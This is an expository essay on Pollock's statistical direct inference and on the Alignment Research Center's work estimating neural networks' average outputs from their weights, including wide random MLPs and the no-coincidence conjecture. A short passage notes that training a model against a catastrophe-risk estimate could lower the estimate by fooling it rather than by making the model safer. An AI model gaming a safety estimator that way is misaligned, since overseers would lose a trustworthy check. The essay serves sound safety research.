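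Sometimes we know that a condition matters without knowing how much. If a medicine makes people drowsy, we should not expect drivers who take it to have the usual accident rate, even if nobody has measured theirs. We can expect their rate to be higher, but we have no basis for expecting a specific value.

### Properties that overlap

A fair die shows a six in 1/6 of rolls. If we narrow the description to even rolls and keep the probability at 1/6, we get the wrong answer, because the correct probability is 1/3. The inference fails because all sixes are even rolls and only half of all rolls are even, so sixes are twice as common among even rolls.

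Pollock generalises this as overlap defeat. Suppose that among B's, every A is a G and every C is a G, but some B's are not G's. The expectable value is then

prob(A/B&C) = prob(A/B) / prob(G/B).

This follows Pollock's 2007 statement, with the letters changed to match the Maryland example. The shorter manuscript has a misprint on the left-hand side, which makes the ratio the value of an unrelated probability.

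We divide by prob(G/B) because all the A's among the B's are also G's, so the proportion of A's in B&G is prob(A/B) divided by prob(G/B). So far this is deduction. Every C among the B's is also a G, which makes B&G a class between B and C, and we use its figure for C as we used Baltimore's. Overlap defeat is therefore subproperty defeat with an intermediate figure that we calculate instead of looking up. It is easy to miss because it can arise even when nobody has published a figure for A's among the G's. Pollock knew of no earlier mention of it.

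With the die, C and G are the same property, so deduction gives the whole answer. Pollock has another example in which it does not. A town's building codes allow only commercial buildings to be grey or to have more than one storey. Suppose everyone obeys the codes and the town has 1,000 buildings, of which 400 are commercial, 100 grey and 200 multi-storey. What share of the multi-storey buildings are grey?

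Given the codes and the numbers, anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent of the multi-storey buildings could be grey. The bare rule gives 10 per cent, the share of grey buildings in the town. But all grey buildings and all multi-storey buildings are commercial, and 40 per cent of the town's buildings are commercial, so we should expect .10/.40, or 25 per cent. About 98 per cent of the ways to choose 200 multi-storey buildings from the 400 commercial ones include between 40 and 60 of the 100 grey buildings, which is 20 to 30 per cent of the 200.

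This also settles which of two incompatible assumptions to make. We might assume that being grey and being multi-storey are independent among all the buildings, so that 20 buildings would be both. Or we might assume that they are independent among the commercial buildings, so that 50 would be both. Pollock says that intuition alone might leave us wondering which to choose, but overlap defeat favors the second.

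Nearly all subsets of the commercial class can be about 25 per cent grey while nearly all subsets of the town match its 10 per cent, as the principle of agreement requires. This is possible because hardly any of the town's subsets lie inside the commercial class. Of all the ways to choose 200 buildings from the 1,000, fewer than 1 in 10^96 include only commercial ones.

### Defeaters that we could build for any inference

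Overlap defeat may prove too much, because any two properties A and C both entail the property "A or C". In the Maryland example, let G be having an accident or having a girlfriend called Martha. Of the 100,000 drivers, 7,000 have an accident and 200 have a girlfriend called Martha, so G has between 7,000 and 7,200 members, and at least 97 per cent of them have an accident. If this were a defeater, we should expect at least 97 per cent of the boyfriends of Marthas to have an accident. But the proportion of G who have an accident would equal the proportion of these boyfriends who do only if all 200 of them did. The same construction would work for any other girlfriend's name.

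Pollock answers that we need "some substantive way" of picking out G, one that does not simply combine the properties already in the inference. A combination such as "A or C" does not work because it contains A and C in every arrangement, so adding this fact to our conditions excludes no arrangements and cannot change the result. The figure of 97 per cent adds nothing either, because it follows from the 7,000 and the 200. Across all the arrangements with those numbers, the average number of accidents among the 200 boyfriends is still 14. The building codes, by contrast, exclude every arrangement in which a house is grey.

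An exact figure for "A or C" would be new information. If we learned that exactly 7,100 drivers have an accident or a girlfriend called Martha, we could calculate that 7,000 + 200 − 7,100 = 100 drivers have both. Half of the 200 boyfriends would then have an accident, and we would need no default.

A defeater must concern a specific property that we can identify. Knowing that some suitable G exists is not enough, because one nearly always does. Counting arrangements with a particular G also differs from counting arrangements that have some G or other. Pollock illustrates the difference with the whole numbers from 0 to 2. There are three pairs in which the first number is smaller than the second: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 2. The first number is 1 in a third of these pairs. But only two numbers, 0 and 1, are smaller than some other number on the list, and 1 is one of those two, so the proportion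 is a half.

### Two figures that conflict

Bernard has symptoms that give him a .6 probability of having a certain disease. Among people with those symptoms, the probability is .7 for those who test positive on one test and .75 for those who test positive on another. Bernard tests positive on both. Neither group of patients includes the other, so subproperty defeat gives no reason to prefer either figure. In his 1990 book, Pollock held that the two inferences defeat each other and leave no conclusion. The philosopher Henry Kyburg would have placed the probability between .7 and .75. Pollock later rejected both answers, because a second positive result ought to make the disease more likely than either result does alone.

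His replacement is the Y-function. Let r be prob(A/B), let s be prob(A/C), and let a be the base rate, which is the probability of A in a wider class U that includes both B and C. The expectable value of prob(A/B&C) is then

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

If s equals a, the formula gives r, so nonclassical direct inference stands. If s differs from a and r is neither 0 nor 1, the formula gives a different value, which takes precedence because it uses more information. A figure for C that differs from the base rate is therefore a third kind of defeater.

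For Bernard the formula gives .21/.255, or about .82. Pollock prints .875, which is the value for a base rate of .5, not .6. We can check the answer by counting. Of 1,000 people with Bernard's symptoms, 600 have the disease. Suppose each test is positive for 400 people, of whom 280 are ill on the first test and 300 on the second. The second test is positive for half of the 600 ill people, so by the principle of agreement we should expect it to be positive for half of the 280 ill people who are positive on the first test, which is 140. It is also positive for 100 of the 400 healthy people, so we should expect it to be positive for a quarter of the 120 healthy people who are positive on the first test, which is 30. Of the 170 people who are positive on both tests, 140 are ill, or about 82 per cent.

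The base rate can matter much more than this. In another of Pollock's examples, a disease has a base rate of .1. Either positive test alone raises the probability of disease to .4, and both together raise it to .8. If we ignored the base rate and used .5, the formula would give about .31 for both tests, so the second positive result would wrongly lower the probability.

The Y-function also gives an answer in some cases where Reichenbach advised making no judgement. If 60 per cent of small dogs, 40 per cent of hunting dogs and half of all dogs live at least twelve years, we should expect half of small hunting dogs to live that long. The function also prevents irrelevant information from protecting a conclusion against relevant information. Pollock imagines that 98 per cent of people with a certain enzyme have a disease, as do 98 per cent of redheads with the enzyme, but only 32 per cent of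 people with the enzyme who are having radiation therapy. Jerome has the enzyme and red hair, and is having the therapy. Because the figure for redheads equals the base rate for people with the enzyme, the Y-function gives .32 as the probability that Jerome has the disease. In 1990 Pollock needed a separate rule for such cases.

Like any default, a value from the Y-function can be defeated. The count assumes that B and C are independent among the A's, and also among the members of U that are not A's. In *Joint Probabilities*, Pollock considers this assumption reasonable for two tests of the same disease but not for two causes of the same effect, such as poisoning and shooting. Suppose a tenth of a population is poisoned and, independently, a tenth is shot. Each cause kills half of the people it affects, independently of the other, and nobody dies of anything else. The death rate is then 9.75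 per cent overall, and 52.5 per cent both among those poisoned and among those shot. For people who are both poisoned and shot, the Y-function gives a death rate of .92, but the true rate is .75.

Tests can violate the assumption in the opposite direction. If two sensors both detect large objects more easily than small ones, a signal from one makes it more likely that the object is large and that the other will detect it too. Pollock recommends applying the formula to large and small objects separately and then combining the results.

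He also tested the formula on data from thirteen people, who each had five seconds to look for the words "box" and "cat" in each of 100 lists of 100 words. For all 78 pairs of people, he compared the formula's value with how often a word was absent when neither person saw it. The ratio of the two averaged .995, with a mean deviation of .013. This is good agreement, but the test is not demanding, because even a wrong base rate would change the result by only about 1 per cent. For example, if a word was absent 90 per cent of the time when one person did not see it, the formula gives .978 for a pair with the correct base rate for "cat" (.65) and .988 with a base rate of .5.

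### A checklist

Before using prob(A/B) as an estimate of prob(A/B&C), we can go through these steps:

1. Calculate the range of values that the known figures allow. If the estimate is outside it, reject the estimate. If no value is possible, at least one of the figures is wrong.
2. Look for a figure for B&C itself, or for any class that includes B&C and lies inside B. Use the figure for the narrowest such class.
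3. Ask whether C has a known effect on A, even if nobody has measured it. If it does, expect a change in that direction.
4. Ask whether, among B's, A and C both guarantee some property G that not every B has. If so, divide prob(A/B) by prob(G/B).
5. Look for a figure for C's in general, and compare it with the base rate. If they differ, use the Y-function, unless B and C are separate causes of A or tend to succeed and fail in the same cases.
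6. Ignore any supposed defeater that we made by combining A, B and C, unless it comes with a figure that we could not have calculated from the others.

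## Estimating a neural network's average output from its weights

Pollock assumes by default that an extra condition makes no difference until we learn otherwise. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, have recently used a similar default to estimate a neural network's average output from its weights, without running the network on examples.

The simplest kind of neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and the number of neurons is the layer's width. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight specific to that connection and adds the results. An activation function then transforms the sum. A popular one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layers between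 the input and the output are called hidden layers. A network with two hidden layers outputs W₃φ(W₂φ(W₁x)), where x is the input, each W is a table of weights, and φ is the activation function. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful.

Suppose the inputs follow a known probability distribution and we want the network's average output. The usual method is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws N random inputs from the distribution, runs the network on each and averages the results. We can measure a method's accuracy by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. If the outputs have a variance of 1, sampling has a mean squared error of 1/N, so 10,000 samples give a typical error of 0.01. Halving that error takes four times as many samples.

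Sampling works badly for rare events. If a network does something harmful on one input in a million, 10,000 samples will contain no such input about 99 per cent of the time. ARC hopes that an estimate based on the weights could reveal such behaviour before it happens.

### The presumption of independence

The idea behind ARC's method comes from mathematics. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) observe that when mathematicians cannot calculate a quantity, they often make a good guess by treating things as independent if they know of no connection between them. For example, if we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we multiply the estimates to get the probability of both. If we later notice a connection, we revise the result.

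For example, about 1 in 14 of the whole numbers near a million is prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect both to be true for about 1 number in 190. But a large prime x must be odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance. Dividing a large prime x by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, and if it is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 is not a multiple of 3 only half the time, compared with two-thirds for numbers in general. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent, to roughly 1 in 145.

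For x and x + 1, we would also begin with a 1 in 190 chance that both are prime, and we would assign probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. Then we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. As with Pollock's second-order probabilities, further information can overturn a conclusion that had probability 1. Christiano and colleagues explain that such a probability covers only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that we have overlooked a connection.

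They ask whether a computer program could reason like this in general. Their proposed program, a heuristic estimator, would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess at the expression's value. They list six properties it should have. For instance, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the parts, and an irrelevant argument should not change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

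*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the numbers from 101 to 120. Before calculating any of them, we can treat each digit as equally likely to be 0 to 9, which gives an average of 4.5 per digit and an estimated total of 90. If the digit for 101 turns out to be d, the estimate changes to 85.5 + d. Since d is 4.5 on average, we expect the revised estimate to be 90. If we expected it to be 92, our current estimate should already be 92.

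The digit for 101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The true total is 78, so correct information has made the estimate slightly worse. This is why the 2022 paper does not require every valid argument to bring an estimator closer to the truth.

Checking whether an estimator can predict its own errors is hard because it means applying the estimator to itself. The 2024 paper therefore also considers an external test, which requires that, over a known distribution of problems, the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with certain other quantities. But for one simple-looking problem about products of normally distributed variables, finding an estimator of a certain linear form that passes the test is at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

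### Competing with sampling

ARC adopted a more concrete goal in 2025. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the aim is to use only "mechanistic" methods to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it roughly means deducing the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples.

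Suppose a network has 2^50 possible inputs, and a rough calculation from its weights gives an average output of 0. We then run it on 100 inputs and get 1 each time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic method should give 100/2^50, which is practically 0, because we have found no structural reason why the other inputs should behave like those 100. Similarly, when we counted all possible worlds equally, the accidents we observed did not change the estimate of .07. ARC's answer is that if the network does return 1 every time, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs to be given that explanation.

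### Carrying a summary from layer to layer

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give a procedure for wide networks with random weights. It takes the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output over all inputs. The networks have L hidden layers, and every layer has width n. The weights are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 2/n. Each input is a list of n independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

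The procedure tracks the distribution of the neurons' values from layer to layer. A full description of that distribution would be far too large to store, so the procedure keeps only some of its cumulants, a standard kind of summary statistic. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. Wu and colleagues choose a maximum order K and drop nearly all cumulants above it.

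With K = 2, the procedure has four steps:

1. Start with the inputs, which all have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance with each other.
2. Use the weights to calculate the means, variances and covariances of the sums in the next layer. This step adds no error of its own.
3. Estimate the effect of the activation function by treating the sums as normally distributed. The mean and variance of each neuron's value then follow from a one-dimensional integral. For the covariance of two neurons, multiply the covariance of their sums by the average slope of the activation function at each neuron. The average slope of ReLU is 1/2 for a sum with mean 0, because the slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones.
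4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, then apply the last table of weights and return the means.

With K = 1, the procedure tracks the neurons' means but only the average of their variances across the layer. It treats different neurons as uncorrelated, which is the presumption of independence applied to a whole layer at once.

We can see the difference in a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. One hidden neuron receives x₁ and the other receives .6x₁ + .8x₂, so both values have variance 1 and their covariance is .6. After ReLU, both have a mean of .399 and a variance of .341. We want the average output of a neuron in the next layer that subtracts one of these values from the other and applies ReLU again.

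If we treat the two hidden neurons as uncorrelated, their difference has a variance of .341 + .341 = .682. A normal variable with mean 0 and that variance averages .33 after ReLU. With K = 2, we estimate the covariance of the two neurons as .6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = .15. This lowers the variance of the difference to .382 and the estimated average to .25, compared with a true average of .18.

Part of the remaining error comes from the covariance, which is really .18. Using that figure would bring the estimate down to .23. The rest comes from treating the difference as normal. Both hidden neurons output zero for 35 per cent of inputs, so their difference is exactly 0 that often, which cannot happen with a normal distribution. In a wide network, each sum has hundreds of terms instead of two, and by the central limit theorem such sums are usually close to normal.

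### What the procedure drops

Wu and colleagues show that the dropped cumulants are small in wide networks with random weights. For the sums in a layer, the average square is of order 1/n for a covariance, 1/n² for a typical third-order cumulant and 1/n³ for a typical fourth-order one. If we keep all cumulants up to order K, the largest ones we drop therefore contribute a mean squared error of order 1/n^K.

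Cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once can be larger. A variance, for example, is the covariance of a neuron with itself, and it does not shrink as the network gets wider. The covariance rule in step 3 is inaccurate for variances because it is only the first term of an infinite series. If two sums have a correlation of 1/16, which is typical at width 256, the first term gives about 98 per cent of the covariance after ReLU. But for the variance of a neuron whose sum has variance 1, it gives .25 instead of .341, however wide the network. Wu and colleagues avoid this error by calculating variances from the square of the activation function, and they treat other repeated neurons in a similar way.

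When K is odd, cumulants of order K + 1 are also too large to ignore if every neuron in them appears an even number of times. The procedure tracks one extra number for all of these together, which is the average variance when K = 1. When Wu and colleagues left out both of these adjustments, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

A higher K makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but requires more computation. At width n there are n³ third-order cumulants, about 17 million at width 256, and applying a table of weights to them takes around n⁴ operations. Wu and colleagues reduce the number of operations with a "factorized" version of the procedure. For K = 3, they write the n³ cumulants as sums of products of entries from three much smaller tables. They then apply the weights to each small table separately, which takes around n³ operations and gives the same estimate.

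| Maximum order K | Mean squared error | Time, basic version | Time, factorized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ |

The table leaves out constant factors, which depend on the number of layers and can be large. In the factorized version, the small tables get longer with every layer, so the time grows with the square of the depth. For K = 3, the main term in the number of operations is 30n³L², or 480n³ for a network with four hidden layers.

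### The two theorems

Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 turn these figures into guarantees for networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions and independent normal weights with variance 2/n, in the limit as the width n grows. We choose a target ε² for the mean squared error, where ε is between 0 and 1. (This ε is the size of an error, unlike the ε in the principle of agreement, which was a share of exceptions.) ε may depend on n, but it must not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n, as 2^(−n) would.

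By Theorem 5.1, the basic version achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Sampling takes the same time up to a constant factor, because it needs about 1/ε² runs of the network and each run takes around n² operations per layer.

By Theorem 5.2, the factorized version takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less than sampling. The guarantee covers only demanding accuracy targets, where ε² is at most of order 1/n². At width 256, ignoring constants, ε² must be 1/65,536 or smaller, and sampling would need at least 65,536 runs to reach that accuracy.

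Both times follow from the table. To meet the target, we choose the smallest K for which 1/n^K is no more than ε². Since K − 1 is too small, 1/n^(K − 1) is greater than ε², so n^(K − 1) is less than 1/ε². The basic version takes time n^(K + 1), which is n² times n^(K − 1), so it is less than n²/ε². For K of 3 or more, the factorized version takes time n^K, which is less than n/ε². For K = 2, factorizing saves no time, so the factorized version still takes n³. This is within n/ε² only if ε² is no more than 1/n², which explains the condition in Theorem 5.2.

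The theorems do not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to general activation functions with more work. The theorems also do not guarantee an advantage at any particular width, since the constant factors could outweigh the factor of n in a narrow or deep network.

### Where the proof averages over weights

The estimate is for one network, but the theorems bound the squared error averaged over all random choices of weights. Wu and colleagues use this averaging in the proof to show both that higher-order cumulants are small and that errors from one layer do not grow too much in the next.

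We can see how errors pass between layers by looking at the means alone. Let d₁, …, dₙ be the errors in the estimated means of the n neurons in one layer. A neuron in the next layer multiplies these errors by its weights and adds them up. When we square this sum and average over the weights, the terms with two different weights average to zero, because the weights are independent and have mean 0. The square of each weight averages 2/n. The average squared error is therefore 2/n times the sum of the squared d's, which is twice the average squared error in the previous layer, whatever the width.

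Now suppose that each weight is proportional to the error it multiplies, rather than random, and that the squared weights still add up to 2, as they do on average for random weights. The weighted errors then all have the same sign, and the squared error is 2 times the sum of the squared d's. That is n times as large as the average for random weights, or 256 times at width 256.

The full proof extends this argument, one layer at a time, to cumulants of every order that the procedure tracks. Each step relies on the new layer's weights being independent of everything before them. This gives an average-case guarantee, which bounds the error averaged over randomly drawn networks, so individual networks can have much larger errors.

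### Experiments on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the procedure on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. They used five random sets of weights for each configuration and took the average of about 17 billion samples as the true value. They measured the amount of computation in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

In networks of width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorized version was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With 4 hidden layers, it was about 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with 8, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In wide networks, the error fell in proportion to 1/n^K, as the theory predicts, but in narrow networks a higher K could make the estimates worse. The error also grew with depth, roughly in proportion to L^K, whereas sampling error does not depend on depth.

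The results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. This suggests that the restriction to polynomials is due more to the difficulty of the proof than to a weakness in the method.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's sum exceeds 3 in networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers. They compared the factorized version with K = 3 to sampling with a similar amount of computation, which allowed 5,695 samples. Sampling becomes nearly useless when the probability is well below 1 in 5,695. The factorized version's typical error was still under 30 per cent of the true value at probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. It outperformed the alternatives until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

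These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, reports that the procedure often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise the code for their hardware.

### Trained and deeper networks

None of these guarantees applies to a trained network. Training adjusts each layer's weights in response to the other layers, so the weights are no longer independent of the earlier layers. According to ARC, particular higher-order cumulants can then become much more important, and a procedure that drops them may miss what matters most about the network.

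Wu and colleagues tried using their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They adjusted its weights to reduce an estimate of the average squared difference between the two outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with samples. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights moved away from their random starting values. Another possible reason is that sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel out, while the procedure's errors can stay in the same direction.

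ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the weights into that layer are random and the weights out of it are trained. ARC does not expect the procedure to work there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. It proposes that a second program collect extra information about the trained weights during training for the estimator to use. ARC reported substantial progress on this problem in 2025 but had not solved it.

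For trained networks in general, Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a part that we can still treat as random. ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator's extra information each time training changes the weights. ARC says we would also need tools for recognising structure as training adds it, and a way to handle realistic inputs, such as messages to a chatbot, for which we have many examples but no formula.

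ARC says that even for random networks, its methods "break down as the depth grows". In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve them, with a prize pool of at least $100,000. The contest began with networks of width 256 and 8 hidden layers, and a later phase used networks with 32 layers. Contestants may use any method, including running the network.

*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, an entry for the 32-layer networks by a contestant who uses the name skibidi toilet (2026), uses a property of ReLU. In these networks, doubling an input doubles the output, so the average output over normally distributed inputs is a known constant times the average over all input directions. The entry estimates the average over directions by cubature, which combines a function's values at carefully chosen points.

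## How agreement differs from averaging over networks

Pollock's inference and ARC's network estimates both begin with a default that is right for nearly all cases of some kind, and both let further information replace it. Neither literature refers to the other, so neither has made the comparison below. Pollock died long before ARC began this work. Wu and colleagues do not cite him, and neither do Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*.

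In this comparison, a network with a particular set of weights corresponds to a subset, and the network's average output corresponds to the proportion of A's in that subset.

| | Agreement | Estimates for random networks |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The subset C, while A and B stay the same | The weights |
| What we examine in the particular case | Only whether C lies inside B | Every weight |
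| What the theorem bounds | The share of subsets outside a margin | The squared error, averaged over networks |
| How the bound shrinks | Like 1/m for subsets of m members | Like 1/n^K for width n, where we choose K |
| What undermines the result in a particular case | A figure for a narrower class, or another defeater | Learning that the weights are not independent random numbers |

Physicists distinguish a quenched average, which keeps the weights fixed and varies the inputs, from an annealed average, which varies the weights too. Wu and colleagues estimate a quenched average, and they average over weights only to measure their error. Pollock's expectable value is more like an annealed average, because we know it before we look at any particular subset. The quenched counterpart for the boyfriends of Marthas would be calculated from details of those 200 men.

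The errors also shrink for different reasons. In a group of 200 drivers, the accident rate typically differs from 7 per cent by about 1.8 percentage points, and we can't reduce that difference by calculation without more information about the group. With a network, all the information is in the weights, so we can reduce the error by tracking more cumulants and using more computing time.

### One neuron and a sum of neurons

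A small calculation, which is not in any of these papers, shows why a network estimator has to use the weights. Take a ReLU neuron with n inputs from a standard normal distribution and n independent normal weights with mean 0 and variance 2/n. Let |w| be the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For any given weights, the neuron's weighted sum of inputs is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation |w|, so its mean output after ReLU is |w|/√(2π).

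Since |w|² is the sum of n squares that each average 2/n, its own average is 2. Its variance is 8/n, so nearly all wide neurons have |w| close to √2 and a mean output close to 1/√π, or .564. At width 256, about 95 per cent of neurons are within .05 of this value. Because the values concentrate in this way, as in the principle of agreement, we can estimate .564 without seeing any weights and nearly always be about right.

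Now let n of these neurons feed into one output, with fresh random weights v₁, …, vₙ of the same kind. If the neurons have mean outputs m₁, …, mₙ, the network's mean output is v₁m₁ + … + vₙmₙ. Averaged over networks, this is exactly 0, because each v is as likely to be negative as positive. But its variance is 2/n times the sum of the squared m's, which averages 2/π whatever the width. The standard deviation is therefore about .8, so although the average over networks is correct, only about 10 per cent of networks have a mean output within .1 of it.

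Reading the weights solves the problem:

| What we read | Estimate of the mean output | Typical error at width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | .80 |
| The output weights | .564 times their sum | .035 |
| All the weights | The sum of each v times its neuron's \|w\|/√(2π) | 0 |

Sampling would need about 1,100 runs of the network to match the middle row. Wu and colleagues' procedure is almost identical to the middle row's method when K = 1, and to the last row's method when K = 2. The last row has no error only because this network has a single hidden layer, which makes the sums that enter ReLU exactly normal.

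The spread of .8 comes from the choice of activation function. ReLU outputs are never negative, so every hidden neuron has a positive mean, and the output weights multiply these same means whatever the input is. If we subtract .564 from each neuron's output, the means nearly vanish, and the spread falls to .035 at width 256 and approaches zero as the width grows. We can then estimate 0 without reading any weights and be close to the truth for nearly all wide networks.

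Dunbar and Aaronson prove a related result for deep networks, using an approximation that holds for wide networks. They keep the inputs fixed and vary the weights. A random network's outputs on different inputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not. For two perpendicular inputs, their formula gives an output correlation of .32 after one hidden layer of ReLUs, .49 after two, .60 after three and .68 after four, and it keeps rising towards 1. So in a deep ReLU network, even more of the output is common to all inputs, and an estimate that ignores the weights leaves out this common part.

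### From a small average error to most networks

The 2026 theorems bound an average error, whereas agreement is about nearly all cases. Markov's inequality connects the two. If nonnegative numbers average μ, at most a fraction μ/t of them can be t or more, since a larger fraction would by itself push the average above μ. When the numbers are squared errors with mean ε², the error is therefore δ or more in at most a fraction ε²/δ² of networks.

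Chebyshev's inequality, used in the short proof of agreement, is Markov's inequality applied to squared distances from an average. Both arguments therefore use Markov's inequality to get from an average square to a claim about nearly all cases. In the example, an estimator that reads only the output weights has a mean squared error of about .00124 at width 256. By Markov's inequality, its error is .1 or more in at most about 12 per cent of networks. The actual figure is about half a per cent, because the errors are close to normally distributed.

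The inequality does not show which networks are exceptions or limit how large their errors are. A mean squared error of one in a million is compatible with an error of 1 for one network in every million. If we are estimating how often a network does something catastrophic, that network might be the one for which accuracy matters.

A small error can also mean little when the true value is tiny. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses the example of a lock that opens on exactly one combination. If there are 10,000 combinations and we guess that a random one has zero chance of opening the lock, our squared error is 1 in 100 million, although we have done no work and learned nothing about the lock. Trying 10,000 random combinations gives the same mean squared error. This is why Wu and colleagues compared their error with the size of the probability when they tested rare events.

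The bound also holds only for networks drawn as the theorem assumes. Suppose someone draws 1,000 random networks of width 256 and keeps the one for which the estimate from the output weights is worst. That network almost certainly has an error above .1, though only half a per cent of random networks do.

### Trained networks are selected

Training also selects networks, far more strongly than picking one out of 1,000 does. We can see the effect by leaving the hidden neurons in the example random and choosing the output weights ourselves. The squares of random output weights add up to about 2, so we choose weights with the same total.

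In the first example, all the output weights are equal and positive. At width 256 the mean output is then about 12.8, which is 16 standard deviations from the average over random networks, so that average is a very poor estimate. But multiplying the sum of the output weights by .564 still gives about 12.8. The estimate based on the actual weights is therefore accurate here, even though nobody drew them at random.

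In the next case, each output weight is proportional to the amount by which its neuron's mean output exceeds .564. These amounts add up to about zero, so the estimate from the output weights is about 0. The true mean output is about .56 at any width. With random output weights, the typical error would be .035 at width 256 and would shrink as the width grew. The estimate fails here because it leaves out the differences between the neurons' mean outputs, and we chose the weights to match those differences.

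With K = 2 the procedure keeps that information, but in deeper networks some cumulants are always missing. This matters for ARC's plan to train models against an estimate of how often they would cause a catastrophe, because such training can lower the estimate either by making the model safer or by making the estimate wrong.

There is little evidence about how well such estimates work in trained networks. Wu and colleagues report a small training experiment of their own and cite Fischer and others, who used means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk about ARC's research, reports that methods using a model's internal workings beat simple sampling at estimating low probabilities. The ARC team then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

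A researcher at ARC describes the strategy for trained networks as trying to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones. Weights that would be very unusual as a random draw may be typical of some other distribution. If we can give the estimator a description of that distribution, an average-case argument might apply again. In Pollock's terms, this replaces a wide reference property with a narrower one that has its own figure, just as the rate for Baltimore replaces the rate for Maryland.

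The researcher's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games without a training set. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning method, together with a random seed, would reproduce its weights. But running that program would repeat the whole training, so the estimator might also need longer descriptions that take less time to use.

Such a description may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe we can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it does on each input. This is one reason ARC wants to collect information about the weights during training. ARC also considers a training method that tries many random networks and keeps an especially unlucky one. A program that monitored the search could report that the network is unlucky but could not give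 a short proof, so the estimator would have to accept the report without one. The researcher concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of structured weights, and calls continued failure "a huge red flag".

### Coincidences that ought to have a reason

The Alignment Research Center's hope for trained networks also depends on the belief that a network cannot be very far from the random-network estimate without a reason. In the example, the mean output was 16 standard deviations from 0 because all the output weights were positive. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) traces this belief to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3's instead of 10 per cent, we would expect somebody to be able to explain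 why.

To make the idea precise, ARC uses reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations on bits (0s and 1s) that never turn two different inputs into the same output. A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. Here n is a number of bits, not a width.

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs (2^40) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each of these would have about a one in a million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such outputs. The chance of getting none would be about 1 in 10^455,000. ARC suggests a way of building random circuits that, for n = 20, gives 400 layers with 20 operations each. There are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so we should not expect even one of them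 to have property P by chance.

Some circuits do have it. One that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones, so it has property P for an obvious reason. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reason of some kind, and that a computer can check it. More exactly, there is an efficient program, the verifier, that receives a circuit and a piece of advice about it. Two conditions must hold:

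- For every circuit with property P, there is some reasonably short advice that the verifier accepts.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, there is no advice that it accepts.

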